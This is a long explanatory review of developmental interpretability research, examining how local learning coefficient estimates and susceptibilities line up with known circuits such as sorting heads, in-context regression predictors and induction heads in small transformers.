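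The cumulative-sum task, which uses running totals instead of sorting, is a useful negative control. The LLC rises and levels off as accuracy reaches 100%, and the network's matrices go directly to their final form. This counts somewhat against the confidence explanation, because this network could presumably also have grown more confident after it became accurate. But it is only one comparison, on a different task.

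For the noisy data, Micurie and Urdshals swapped neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists with a probability of 40% divided by the gap between them. The heads did not divide the vocabulary and the LLC did not fall. This result is equally consistent with vocabulary-splitting or confidence causing the fall, because noisy answers also prevent the network from becoming certain.

The noisy network also went through a change that did not show up in the LLC. After about 2,400 steps, its heads settled into opposing roles, and the matrices became more regular and lower in rank. Micurie and Urdshals suggest that their other measures may exaggerate this change because those measures treat the attention and copying matrices as independent.

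In the networks with extra heads, the LLC responds inconsistently to similar changes. Some heads develop a negative diagonal in the copying matrix, so attending to a number lowers its score. Urdshals and Nasufi call this copy-suppression. One head in the four-head network makes this change as the LLC drops sharply, but when a head in the three-head network makes it around step 5,900, the LLC shows no corresponding change.

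The LLC also doesn't reflect a slower change. Sorting depends on the difference between two numbers, not their absolute size, so the matrices should look much the same when both numbers increase by one. Micurie and Urdshals call this translational symmetry. In the one-head and two-head networks, it keeps increasing after the LLC has levelled off. The LLC isn't necessarily wrong here, because weights can become more regular while remaining just as constrained.

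### Changing the gaps between numbers

Urdshals and Urdshals also changed the data to see what determines how the heads specialise. In the standard lists, neighbouring numbers in sorted order are about 4.7 apart on average. When they selected lists with an average gap of 2.2, the heads first divided the vocabulary into more, smaller ranges. One head's ranges then shrank while the LLC kept falling. When the LLC reached its minimum, that head began to develop copy-suppression, and the other head took over the whole vocabulary.

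Ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly, so the head makes a small adjustment to a network that could already sort without it.

This experiment shows that changing the data can alter both the circuit and the LLC curve. It doesn't show that the circuit caused the change in the curve, because the researchers always computed the LLC on the training distribution, which also changed. The fall in the LLC also didn't bring better generalisation, since the loss on lists with ordinary gaps increased as the ranges shrank.

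The agreement on timing is also not fully independent, because Urdshals and Urdshals chose the boundaries between training stages partly by eye, using the loss, the LLC and the matrices together. Across three seeds of the standard two-head network, they found that the number of vocabulary ranges varied by at most one and the other results did not change.

### Two ways to infer a line from examples

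In-context linear regression uses sequences of pairs, each consisting of an input vector $x$ and a number $y$. A hidden vector $t$, called the task, relates them by $y=t\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The network has to infer $t$ from the earlier pairs and use it to predict $y$ for the next input.

The best prediction depends on how the researchers choose the tasks. If they draw a new $t$ from a standard normal distribution for every sequence, the best predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples but pulls the estimate towards zero:

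$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ contain the inputs and answers seen so far. If the researchers instead use a fixed set of $M$ tasks, the best predictor averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit the examples:

$$\hat t_M=\frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\,t_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $E_m$ is task $m$'s total squared error on the examples. This predictor is called dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It needs to know the training tasks, while ridge does not.

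Suppose $x$ is a single number, $\sigma^2=0.125$, and the training tasks are $1$ and $-0.5$. After one example with $x=1$ and $y=0.5$, ridge estimates $t=0.5/1.125\approx0.44$. The squared error is 0.25 for the first task and 1 for the second. Their weights are therefore $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-4}$, and dMMSE estimates $t\approx0.93$. With many examples from either training task, both methods approach the correct answer.

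### Falling LLC in a regression transformer

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on a new linear regression task in each sequence, so ridge regression was the best predictor. The network first learned to predict about zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. The estimated LLC then fell until about step 320,000, while the network's performance on typical sequences kept improving.

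During the fall, many weights in the final layer normalisation went to zero, even though training used no weight decay or dropout. Each of these weights scales one dimension of the network's internal vector, so the network came to base its predictions on only a handful of dimensions. Parameters that affect only the other dimensions no longer influenced the predictions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for part of the fall.

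The counting argument holds only if the weights reach exactly zero. As in grokking, weights that only shrink could lower the estimated LLC without lowering the LLC itself. This matters here because the weights in several of the earlier normalisation layers became small without getting very close to zero.

The same stages appeared in five seeds, but their timing varied too little to test whether the fall comes earlier or later when the collapse does. One could instead hold the normalisation weights fixed during training and measure how much of the fall remains.

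The network also got worse at learning from examples whose inputs were much larger than usual. As with the sorting network trained on closely spaced numbers, this loss of generality does not show up in performance on typical data. Free energy favors a lower LLC, but this only partly explains why the LLC fell. Hoogland and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled at the more complex solution in the first place.

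### A general solution that gives way

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll and colleagues trained larger two-layer transformers on between 1 and 32,768 fixed tasks, and one on unlimited tasks. The trained networks behaved like dMMSE with up to 128 tasks and like ridge with 362 or more. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks approached ridge first and then moved to dMMSE, and their loss on new tasks fell and then rose again. That loss was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128.

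The researchers explain this with the free-energy formula. With few tasks, dMMSE should have a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge, so training should go directly to it. With more tasks, dMMSE should still have a lower loss but a higher LLC, so the formula favours ridge early in training because it is simpler, and dMMSE later because it is more accurate. With very many tasks, dMMSE improves the loss so little that the network should stay at ridge throughout a practical training run.

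To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. The estimates for dMMSE-like networks rose with the number of tasks and, as the explanation requires, passed the value for ridge at about the point where the temporary ridge phase appeared. But the estimates levelled off above 32 tasks, although an exact dMMSE predictor must store eight numbers for each task, or 1,024 for 128 tasks. They suggest that the trained networks may approximate dMMSE incompletely.

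The plateau does not refute the explanation. The difference in loss between the two predictors keeps shrinking as the number of tasks grows, so the switch should still come later even if the difference in LLC stays the same. The lack of LLC estimates during the transition is a more serious gap. The value for ridge comes from networks that ended near ridge after training on many tasks, not from those that passed near it. The results therefore don't show that the LLC rises as networks move away from ridge.

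The Bayesian theory predicts that dMMSE will eventually replace ridge for any finite number of tasks, but networks above the threshold never left ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity and insufficient training, among other causes, without reaching a conclusion. They also acknowledge that this trade-off does not explain transitions in which the LLC falls, such as grokking. The falls in sorting and in Hoogland and colleagues' regression network therefore remain unexplained too.

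### Does a known predictor amount to a known circuit?

Ridge and dMMSE specify what a network should answer, but not how it should compute the answer. Two networks could both match ridge even if one solves for $t$ directly and the other improves a guess step by step. Closeness to ridge therefore doesn't identify any heads or weights to ablate, so it can't test whether a refined LLC identifies the right component. It can only test whether the LLC changes when the network's behaviour shifts from matching one predictor to matching the other.

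Even the match in behaviour depends on the inputs. The two predictors differ most when there are few examples, so late predictions are weak evidence of which one a network resembles. Carroll and colleagues compared behaviour across training using 512 sequences generated from one task that all their training sets shared. They say it is unclear whether the networks match either predictor on every input. Ridge continues to work when the inputs are unusually large, but Hoogland and colleagues' network became worse on such inputs while improving on typical ones. Comparing the network with ridge on typical sequences would not reveal that difference.

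If a known circuit must rest on reverse engineering and interventions, then in-context linear regression has a known target but no known circuit. List sorting comes much closer to having one, because the weights show which numbers each head attends to and copies.

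## Induction heads in a two-layer language model

The induction circuit forms in transformers trained on ordinary text. It consists of a few heads that researchers can identify, score and ablate, whereas in-context regression has no particular heads to remove. Researchers have compared the induction heads with LLC estimates in a small language model, first for the whole network and then for each head.

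### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

When a text contains the tokens A B and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. It does this for almost any A and B, including pairs that are rare in the training data, so it does not depend on having memorised common pairs.

A single attention head cannot do this. Where it attends depends on how the current token compares with each earlier one, but finding B requires information about which token came just before each position. The task therefore requires two heads in different layers. Suppose a model splits the name Dursley into *D*, *urs* and *ley*, the name has appeared once, and the text has just reached a second *D*.

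1. At the first *urs*, a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and copies information about *D* into the vector for *urs*.
2. At the second *D*, an induction head in the second layer compares the current token with what the previous-token head wrote at each earlier position. The match is at *urs*.
3. The induction head attends to *urs* and copies it to the output, so *urs* becomes a likely next token.

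Three scores help to detect the circuit. The previous-token score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token just before the current one. The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of random tokens that contains a pair A B and a later A, and measures how strongly a head attends from the second A back to B. The tokens are random so that familiar phrases don't affect the score. (Hoogland and colleagues define the prefix-matching score as attention to the first A, presumably by mistake.) The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. A lower score means that the model gains more from the extra context.

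Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the drop in loss from the 50th token of the context to the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. Loss in nats uses the natural logarithm, so a drop of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. The loss curve has a visible bump in this window. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much from context.

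Nearly all these models saw the same tokens in the same order, so something in the data could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to make induction easier. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the keys at two neighbouring positions:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

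Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A key now carries information about the preceding token, so induction no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys learned to use context, and larger models learned to do so earlier than usual.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports more than 50,000 ablations, each removing a single head. In small attention-only models, which have no MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. The paper considers this strong causal evidence, but its evidence for large models is mainly correlational. The LLC comparisons use a small attention-only model, where the evidence for the circuit is best.

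### Parts that learn at different speeds

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the circuit forms. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again. The labels change at random between sequences, so the network has to find the matching character and copy its label. The loss stays on a plateau while the network does no better than chance at choosing between the two labels, then falls suddenly as induction heads form.

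To find out what causes the sudden fall, they used a technique they call clamping. It holds selected activations at the values a finished circuit would produce, starting from the first training step, while the network learns everything else.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
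| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Much the same |
| First layer's attention and copying | Matching and copying in the second layer | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| First layer and matching | Copying the label to the output | Smooth fall |
| Copying the label to the output | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
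| First layer and copying the label to the output | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the circuit has three interacting parts: the first layer's previous-token operation, the matching, and copying the label to the output. The network learns each part smoothly when the other two are in place, but learning all three together produces a sudden change.

A network that outputs the product $abc$ and is trained to output 1 shows why. The gradient on $a$ is proportional to $bc$, so when all three numbers are 0.1, $a$ changes at about 1% of the speed it would if $b$ and $c$ were already 1. All three therefore grow slowly at first, then speed up as they increase each other's gradients.

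Training on more characters slowed only the matching part of the circuit, and adding more labels slowed only the copying part. Two networks could therefore form the circuit equally late for different reasons.

The circuit does not form all at once, which complicates any comparison with an LLC curve. The curve might change direction when the first-layer part has formed, when matching begins to work, or when the whole circuit starts to improve predictions. The previous-token score alone may be a poor guide to the last of these, since giving the model perfect previous-token attention barely changed how it learned in this task.

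The same experiments show that ablating a single head can be misleading. Removing the strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head on its own reached 98% accuracy. The other heads together could replace it, so testing a head with its alternatives switched off better shows what that head can do.

### Five stages in a small language model

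Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer and about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Head names here give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer.

They estimated the LLC throughout training and divided the run into five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Loss | Estimated LLC | What the network learned |
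|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Falls | Rises | Which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Falls | Rises | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Falls | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Falls | Rises | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Falls | Mostly levels off | No significant change found |

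Several measurements support the last column. Around step 900, the network's predictions came closest to those of an ideal predictor that sees only the current token, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Removing positional information barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. During LM3, the previous-token scores of heads 0:1 and 0:4 rose. During LM4, the prefix-matching scores of heads 1:6 and 1:7 rose and the in-context learning score dropped.

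The estimated LLC therefore fell during the stage named for previous-token heads and rose during the stage named for induction heads. However, the previous-token scores of heads 0:1 and 0:4 kept rising through LM4, so these two heads were developing both while the LLC fell and while it rose.

The circuit had also begun to form earlier, during LM2, when some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token. In the same stage, the heads of the future circuit began to compose, meaning that the second-layer heads' weights increasingly read from the part of the residual stream that the first-layer heads write to. The circuit was therefore forming during LM2, LM3 and LM4, while the estimated LLC rose, fell and rose again, so neither a rise nor a fall in the estimate is a distinctive sign that the circuit is forming.

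### Why the LLC might fall in LM3

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall in the estimated LLC during LM3 may be related to interactions between heads, and they recommend further study. If a component's weights become more constrained when it joins a circuit, the LLC should rise as previous-token heads form. The estimate fell instead, so either something else must have freed more directions than these heads constrained, or the estimate must have fallen for another reason.

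Results from a one-layer network give some reason to doubt that the fall in the two-layer network's estimated LLC is related to induction. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer network on text and found that its estimated LLC also fell, between steps 400 and 900, although a network of this kind cannot form an induction circuit. In both networks, the fall comes before a noticeable bump in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the cause closely.

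The sampler may contribute, since parameters with lower loss may lie close to the checkpoint just before the loss drops. At the $n\beta\approx22$ used here, sampling nearby parameters whose loss is 0.1 lower could reduce the estimate by about 2. The strong localisation makes this less likely, and Hoogland and colleagues report that it kept their estimates stable throughout training.

However, strong localisation makes the curve reflect mainly strongly constrained directions. The paper gives the localisation strength for the two-layer network as 100 in one place and 200 in another. Under the quadratic formula, a direction needs a curvature of about 5 at the first value, or 9 at the second, to count for half its full weight. A fall in the curve could therefore mean that some directions became less steep without becoming free.

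Wang and colleagues later found that the extent of LM3 varied when they repeated the estimates on other text datasets. On some datasets the fall in the LLC flattened out, and on the others it ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000. They think a small change in their sampler settings, from $n\beta=23$ to 30, is a likelier cause than the choice of text. The curve kept its coarse shape on most datasets, but LM3 lasts only about 2,000 steps and is the only stage in which the LLC clearly falls, so its boundaries matter more than most.

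The smeared-key architecture could test the explanation because it lets a network do induction without previous-token heads. If the fall depends on those heads, it should disappear in this network. If it remains while induction heads form early, previous-token heads are not its cause.

### Stages defined by the LLC curve

Hoogland and colleagues took the stage boundaries in the table from the LLC curve itself, so the table is weaker evidence than it seems that changes in the LLC line up with changes in the network. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was close enough to zero. Then they looked for changes in the network's behaviour and structure to match each stage.

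The five stages cover the whole run, so every change has to fall inside one of them. Suppose the LLC curve had been unrelated to the circuit and levelled off at steps 3,000, 7,500 and 12,000. A researcher could still have reported that prefix-matching rose mainly between steps 7,500 and 12,000 and named that stage after induction heads. Finding an interpretable change within a stage is therefore almost no evidence that the LLC detected it.

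The evidence is how closely changes start or stop at the boundaries. It is good for the boundary at step 900, where predictions from the current token reach their best score, the two-layer network first uses position, and performance on common sequences suddenly improves. The one-layer network also has a boundary at step 900, with the same changes. It has another at step 400, which the paper does not interpret.

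The boundary between LM3 and LM4 is less clear, because the previous-token scores rise on both sides of it. The increase in the prefix-matching score during LM4 is better evidence. That score was defined in 2022, so Hoogland and colleagues did not devise it to fit their curve.

The procedure also leaves some choices to the researcher, which Hoogland and colleagues list as the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of the logarithm and the tolerance for a slope near zero. Once these are fixed, a program can place the boundaries without using the head scores. This prevents one kind of bias, but the researcher can still search through many measures afterwards.

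They repeated the training with five seeds. All five LLC curves showed the first four stages, and in three of them LM5 split into further stages. The shape of the curve is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. But the comparison across seeds includes only loss and LLC curves, not head scores, so it doesn't show whether the turns in the LLC curve come earlier or later when the circuit does.

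One could remove the circularity by finding the turning points of each head score separately, with the same smoothing and rule, before looking at the LLC. The scores and the LLC could then each have turning points that are missing from the other.

### Telling the heads apart

Wang and colleagues estimated a weight-refined LLC for each of the 16 heads in the same kind of network and compared the curves with what the heads do.

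To classify the heads, they replaced each head's output with its average and, from 100,000 text samples, collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They then sorted these tokens by the pattern the head seemed to help with. Many heads help predict what they call multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens in between, such as *prevent … from*.

| Heads | Type | Examples of their role |
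|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | Previous-token | Supply the induction heads |
| 0:5 | Current-token | Attends almost entirely to the current token; role not fully understood |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | First-layer multigram | Common phrases; 0:7 also helps with brackets |
| 1:0 to 1:5 | Second-layer multigram | Numbers, dates and set phrases; 1:5 closes brackets and quotation marks |
| 1:6, 1:7 | Induction | Continue repeated sequences |

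The refined LLC curves start out similar and then separate. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched these types. A drift shared by all the curves during training could not have produced these groups.

The match would be unlikely by chance. A random split of the second layer into groups of two and six would put the two induction heads in the smaller group with a probability of 1 in 28. A random split of the first layer into groups of two, one and five would match the head types with a probability of 1 in 168. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence because they take the number and size of the groups as given. The multigram type is also a catch-all for heads that fit none of the other descriptions. Wang and colleagues report that other random initialisations support their conclusions.

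In the second layer, heads with a higher final refined LLC estimate tended to have memorised more multigrams. The induction heads and the bracket head 1:5, which follow simple rules, had lower estimates. This agrees with the reading of the LLC as the amount of information needed to specify the weights. A high refined LLC is not a sign of an important circuit, since two of the best-understood heads in the network have low values.

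Other measurements in the same paper also separate the types of head. The loss caused by ablating a head distinguishes the previous-token heads and the current-token head during training, and the Hessian trace partly separates the types. The refined LLC can therefore locate known types of head, but these results alone do not show that an LLC is needed to do so.

### Two induction heads that form at different times

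On the training text, heads 1:6 and 1:7 finish with almost the same refined LLC. Wang and colleagues distinguished them by measuring the loss on code from GitHub instead. They expected the estimates to rise for induction heads, because code often repeats variable names and syntax, and to fall for heads specialised in phrases rare in code. Both predictions were correct, and the estimate for 1:6 ended well above that for 1:7.

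From this they predicted that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. They checked by ablating each head and reading the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. The passages for 1:6 contained more punctuation, special characters and other structural patterns. The LLC result came before the ablation result, so the ablation could have contradicted their prediction, although judging a few selected passages leaves room for interpretation.

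The code-refined curve for head 1:6 reaches its steepest point and its peak several thousand steps later than the curve for 1:7. If each peak marks when a head becomes useful for induction, 1:7 should start to contribute first.

To test this, Wang and colleagues measured the in-context learning score at every checkpoint with one induction head ablated. With 1:7 removed, the remaining improvement from context should come mainly from 1:6, and it appeared at about the time the refined LLC of 1:6 peaked. With 1:6 removed, the improvement coincided with the peak for 1:7. The LLC refined to the weights of both heads together peaked when the score with neither head ablated stopped dropping.

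This is a better test than ablating the head of interest and measuring the damage. Singh and colleagues' experiments show that one induction head can make up for the loss of another, so the damage may be small even when the ablated head works well. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are also in the same layer, so removing one doesn't change the other's input.

The refined LLC has some of the specificity that the whole-network curve lacks, because each head's curve matches that head's own development better than the other head's, in the same run and on the same schedule. But there are only two heads, and their order would match by chance half the time, so the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the times agree. The comparison is also somewhat flexible, because the time of formation could be defined as a steepest point, a peak or the end of a drop.

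The curve moves in a different direction from the one in LM3. Wang and colleagues describe heads specialising rapidly, when the refined LLC rises, and then going through a period of refinement, when it falls. The rise agrees with the expectation that joining a circuit constrains a head's weights. The whole-network LLC could still fall while one head's refined LLC rises if other heads lose constraints at the same time.

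### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to look for a circuit that nobody had described. A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams, but more complicated ones may need heads in both layers to work together. They guessed that the heads would start doing this around LM3, when a two-layer network starts to behave differently from a one-layer network, and that it would displace some of what the heads had learned before.

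To measure the displacement, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data distribution for the refined LLC. Each estimate measured how tightly the patterns a one-layer network can learn constrained a head. These estimates began to diverge from the ordinary ones around LM3. The first-layer multigram heads were among those with the largest relative decrease. This was unexpected, because ablations showed that those heads helped predict multigrams throughout training.

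The researchers propose that the first-layer heads stopped predicting many simple multigrams themselves and began passing information to the second-layer multigram heads. They tested this in several ways that do not use the LLC.

The most direct test concerns head 1:5, which closes brackets. Wang and colleagues used path patching: they replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, recorded how the output of 1:5 changed, and inserted only that changed output into an otherwise normal run. Any increase in the loss must therefore come from what 1:5 no longer receives from those heads. On sentences with nested brackets, the substitution began to increase the loss at about the point in training when they had predicted the change of role. On sentences without nesting, it increased the loss during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training.

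Composition scores, which measure the overlap between what one head writes and another reads, give broader but less direct evidence. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and rose together during LM4. The prediction of individual phrases also moved between layers. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped predict *ago* in phrases such as *years ago*, and by the end of training head 1:0 had taken over this role.

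The circuit therefore has support independent of the LLC, but the evidence is stronger for head 1:5 than for the other second-layer heads. Path patching shows that 1:5 uses the first-layer heads for nested brackets. The evidence for the other heads consists of composition scores and examples of phrases that changed places. Overlapping weights show that one head could read another's output, but not that the prediction depends on it.

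LM5, the stage in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change, cannot serve as a control period without change. According to Wang and colleagues, the refined LLCs of the second-layer heads on the one-layer network's predictions began to fall during LM5, and the composition scores of head 0:5 dropped sharply early in that stage. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce a plateau in the LLC of the whole network, so a network can reorganise some of its heads without creating a new stage.

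### Recovering known heads and finding new ones

Most of the agreement between the LLC measurements and the known circuit in this network comes from recovering heads that people already understood. Recovering them is a fair test of whether the LLC contains information about the circuit, but someone examining an unfamiliar network would have to use that information without already knowing the circuit.

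Without labels, clustering the curves would have shown that two second-layer heads developed differently from the other six. A researcher would still have needed attention patterns and ablations to learn that those two heads continue repeated sequences. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for the whole-network curve, which can flag a change that someone then has to interpret.

The findings on the code specialisation of head 1:6 and on the multigram circuit come closer to unaided discovery, since in both cases an LLC result led to a hypothesis that the researchers then tested by other means. However, they chose code because they already knew it contains many induction patterns, and the one-layer network because earlier work had shown what such networks can learn. Researchers looking for an unfamiliar circuit would not know which dataset to try.

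Other methods might also have found these results. The network has only 64 pairs of a first-layer head and a second-layer head, so a researcher could calculate every pair's composition score at every checkpoint and notice the turn during LM4. Ablating each of the 16 heads at every checkpoint is also practical, and Wang and colleagues did so for comparison.

An exhaustive search takes a lot of compute in a large model. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, because larger models have more heads and take more compute to run. The compute needed to estimate a refined LLC for every head grows at the same rate if the number of sampling steps stays fixed, because each head needs its own set of sampling chains. A whole-network LLC avoids the extra factor for the number of heads but does not locate the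 circuit.

A blind trial would measure the benefit more fairly. In a network whose circuits nobody has studied, one team would use refined LLCs to identify heads that belong together and the training steps at which they change. A second team would use ablations and composition scores, with the same computing budget. Researchers who had seen neither team's list would then test the proposed heads by intervention, along with some that neither team had chosen, to find out how many circuits each method had missed.

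## Susceptibilities and data reweighting

To measure a refined LLC on particular data, researchers must decide which data might reveal something about a head. Susceptibilities reduce this guesswork by measuring how each head responds to many thousands of individual tokens. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) introduced the method and tested it on the two-layer language model whose induction heads were already known.

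### How a head responds to a change in the data

A susceptibility uses the same sampler as the LLC. For a head $C$, let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying the average of $\phi_C$ by $n\beta$ gives the head's estimated refined LLC.

Now suppose that a small fraction $h$ of the training data is replaced by data from another source, such as computer code. The sampler will then avoid settings that do badly on code, and the average of $\phi_C$ will change. The susceptibility $\chi$ is the rate of this change, divided by $n\beta$:

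$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi_C]\,\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\ L'-L)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the original data and $L'$ is the loss on the new source. The second equality holds because mixing in the new data adds $h(L'-L)$ to the loss, which makes settings with a high $L'-L$ less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high $\phi_C$, the average of $\phi_C$ falls. Researchers can therefore calculate the response to every new source from the same samples, drawn with the original data.

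The new source can be as small as one token $y$ after one context $x$. If $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

$$\chi_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L)$$

Averaging this over the tokens of a dataset should give the head's susceptibility to the whole dataset. Baker and colleagues checked this for every head and dataset. The two quantities had a correlation of 0.958 and a fitted slope of 9.79, close to the 10 that the mixing fraction implied.

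With the sampler settings used here ($n\beta=30$ and a localisation strength of 300), a direction needs a curvature of 10 to get half its full weight in the quadratic formula. These measurements therefore mainly reflect steep directions, as the earlier LLC estimates for this network did.

### What the sign means

Baker and colleagues associate a negative susceptibility with expression, where the head helps predict the token, and a positive one with suppression, where the head works against it. They reason that if disturbing a head in ways that raise the overall loss also makes a token less likely, the head was probably helping to predict it.

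To see where zero lies on this scale, suppose half of the sampler's draws leave the overall loss unchanged and the other half raise it by 2.

| Change in the token's loss when the overall loss rises by 2 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|
| +5 | −1.5 |
| +2 | 0 |
| 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1.5 |

Disturbing the head does not affect the token in the third row, yet the susceptibility is positive. This is because a susceptibility of zero means that a token depends on the head as much as the average token does.

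Baker and colleagues subtract each head's mean over all tokens before analysing the values. They argue that this leaves only the covariance between $\phi_C$ and the token's own loss, whose sign would distinguish expression from suppression. But the subtraction also removes the mean of that covariance over all tokens, so zero corresponds to the average token. A positive value means that the head helps with this token less than usual. The head may also suppress the token, but we can't tell from the sign alone.

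### Pairing patterns with heads

To look for structure, Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen text datasets. For each layer, they built a matrix with a row for every token in its context and a column for each of the eight heads. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combination of columns that varies most across the rows, then the combination at right angles to it that varies most, and so on.

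Each component gives every token a score and every head a weight, called a loading. The tokens with extreme scores indicate a pattern in the data, and the loadings show which heads respond to it together.

| Component | Variance in first layer | Variance in second layer | Tokens with extreme scores | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All on the same side |
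| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns | Induction circuit against the rest |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets at one end | One side includes three heads known to help with brackets |

An induction pattern here is a repeated pair of tokens in which the second normally follows the first at most 5% of the time. The second component has positive loadings on the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, the current-token head 0:5, and the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, and negative loadings on all other heads.

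The same division appears in all four seeds that Baker and colleagues examined, although different heads form the circuit in each. In the second seed, for example, the only induction head is 1:0. The method is therefore not just picking out a fixed position in the architecture.

PCA guarantees part of this result. The first component gives every head a similar loading, so the second, which is at right angles to it, must give some heads positive loadings and others negative ones. The evidence is in which heads are on each side. Two of the seeds have two induction heads each, and the other two have one each. Given these group sizes, a random split of the second layer would pick out the induction heads in all four seeds about once in 50,000 tries.

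The first layer is a slightly less independent test. An idealised induction circuit has no current-token head like 0:5. Earlier ablations had not fully explained what this head does, and later work with susceptibilities defines the circuit to include it. The head's positive loading may be a discovery about the circuit, but confirming this would require an intervention.

The second component explains very little of the total variance, but it explains about 39% of the variance left over after the first component in layer 1 and 45% in layer 2. Whether the first component's large size matters depends on where that component comes from.

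Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as word segmentation: the network has learned to divide a stream of tokens into words. Their estimator suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of it. They run one set of chains that moves only the head's weights and another that moves all the weights, and combine them as

$$\hat\chi_{xy} = -\mathbb{E}_C[\phi_C(\ell_{xy}-L)] + \mathbb{E}_C[\phi_C]\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_{xy}-L]$$

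The last factor comes from moving the whole network and is the same for every head, so this is not an ordinary covariance, as it would be if both averages of $\ell_{xy}-L$ came from the same chains. If a token's loss rises especially sharply when all the weights move, its susceptibility increases for every head. This would produce a first component with nearly equal loadings.

The tokens fit this explanation. Word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets are often easy to predict, so disturbing the network can increase their loss a lot. The start of a new word is hard for even the undisturbed network to predict. Recalculating the susceptibilities with head-only chains for both averages would show how much of the first component remains.

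This shared term could also explain an awkward result in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), which reports that every head's average susceptibility to induction patterns is positive before standardisation. Taken literally, the sign rule would mean that even the induction heads suppress repetition. The differences between heads are therefore more informative than the signs of the raw values.

### When the response appears

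In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked the average susceptibility to induction patterns over training. It was small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began to rise rapidly sometime before step 10,000.

The slow increase starts at about the same time as composition scores between the previous-token and induction heads begin to rise. The rapid increase comes closer in time to the rise in prefix-matching, most of which happens between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Unlike the whole-network LLC, the susceptibility to induction patterns mainly increases while the circuit forms. It is also tied to one kind of token, which makes it easier to interpret than a turn in the whole-network curve.

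The second component grows over the same period. Wang, Baker and colleagues found that it accounts for 2.3% of the variance among induction tokens at step 9,000 and 6.4% at step 17,500. But they chose these checkpoints for being near the boundaries of a stage in the LLC curve. The comparison shows that most of the change happens within that stage, but not whether it begins or ends at the boundaries.

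The other seeds have similar curves, but the study does not test whether these shift when a circuit forms unusually early or late.

### Could someone find the circuit without knowing it?

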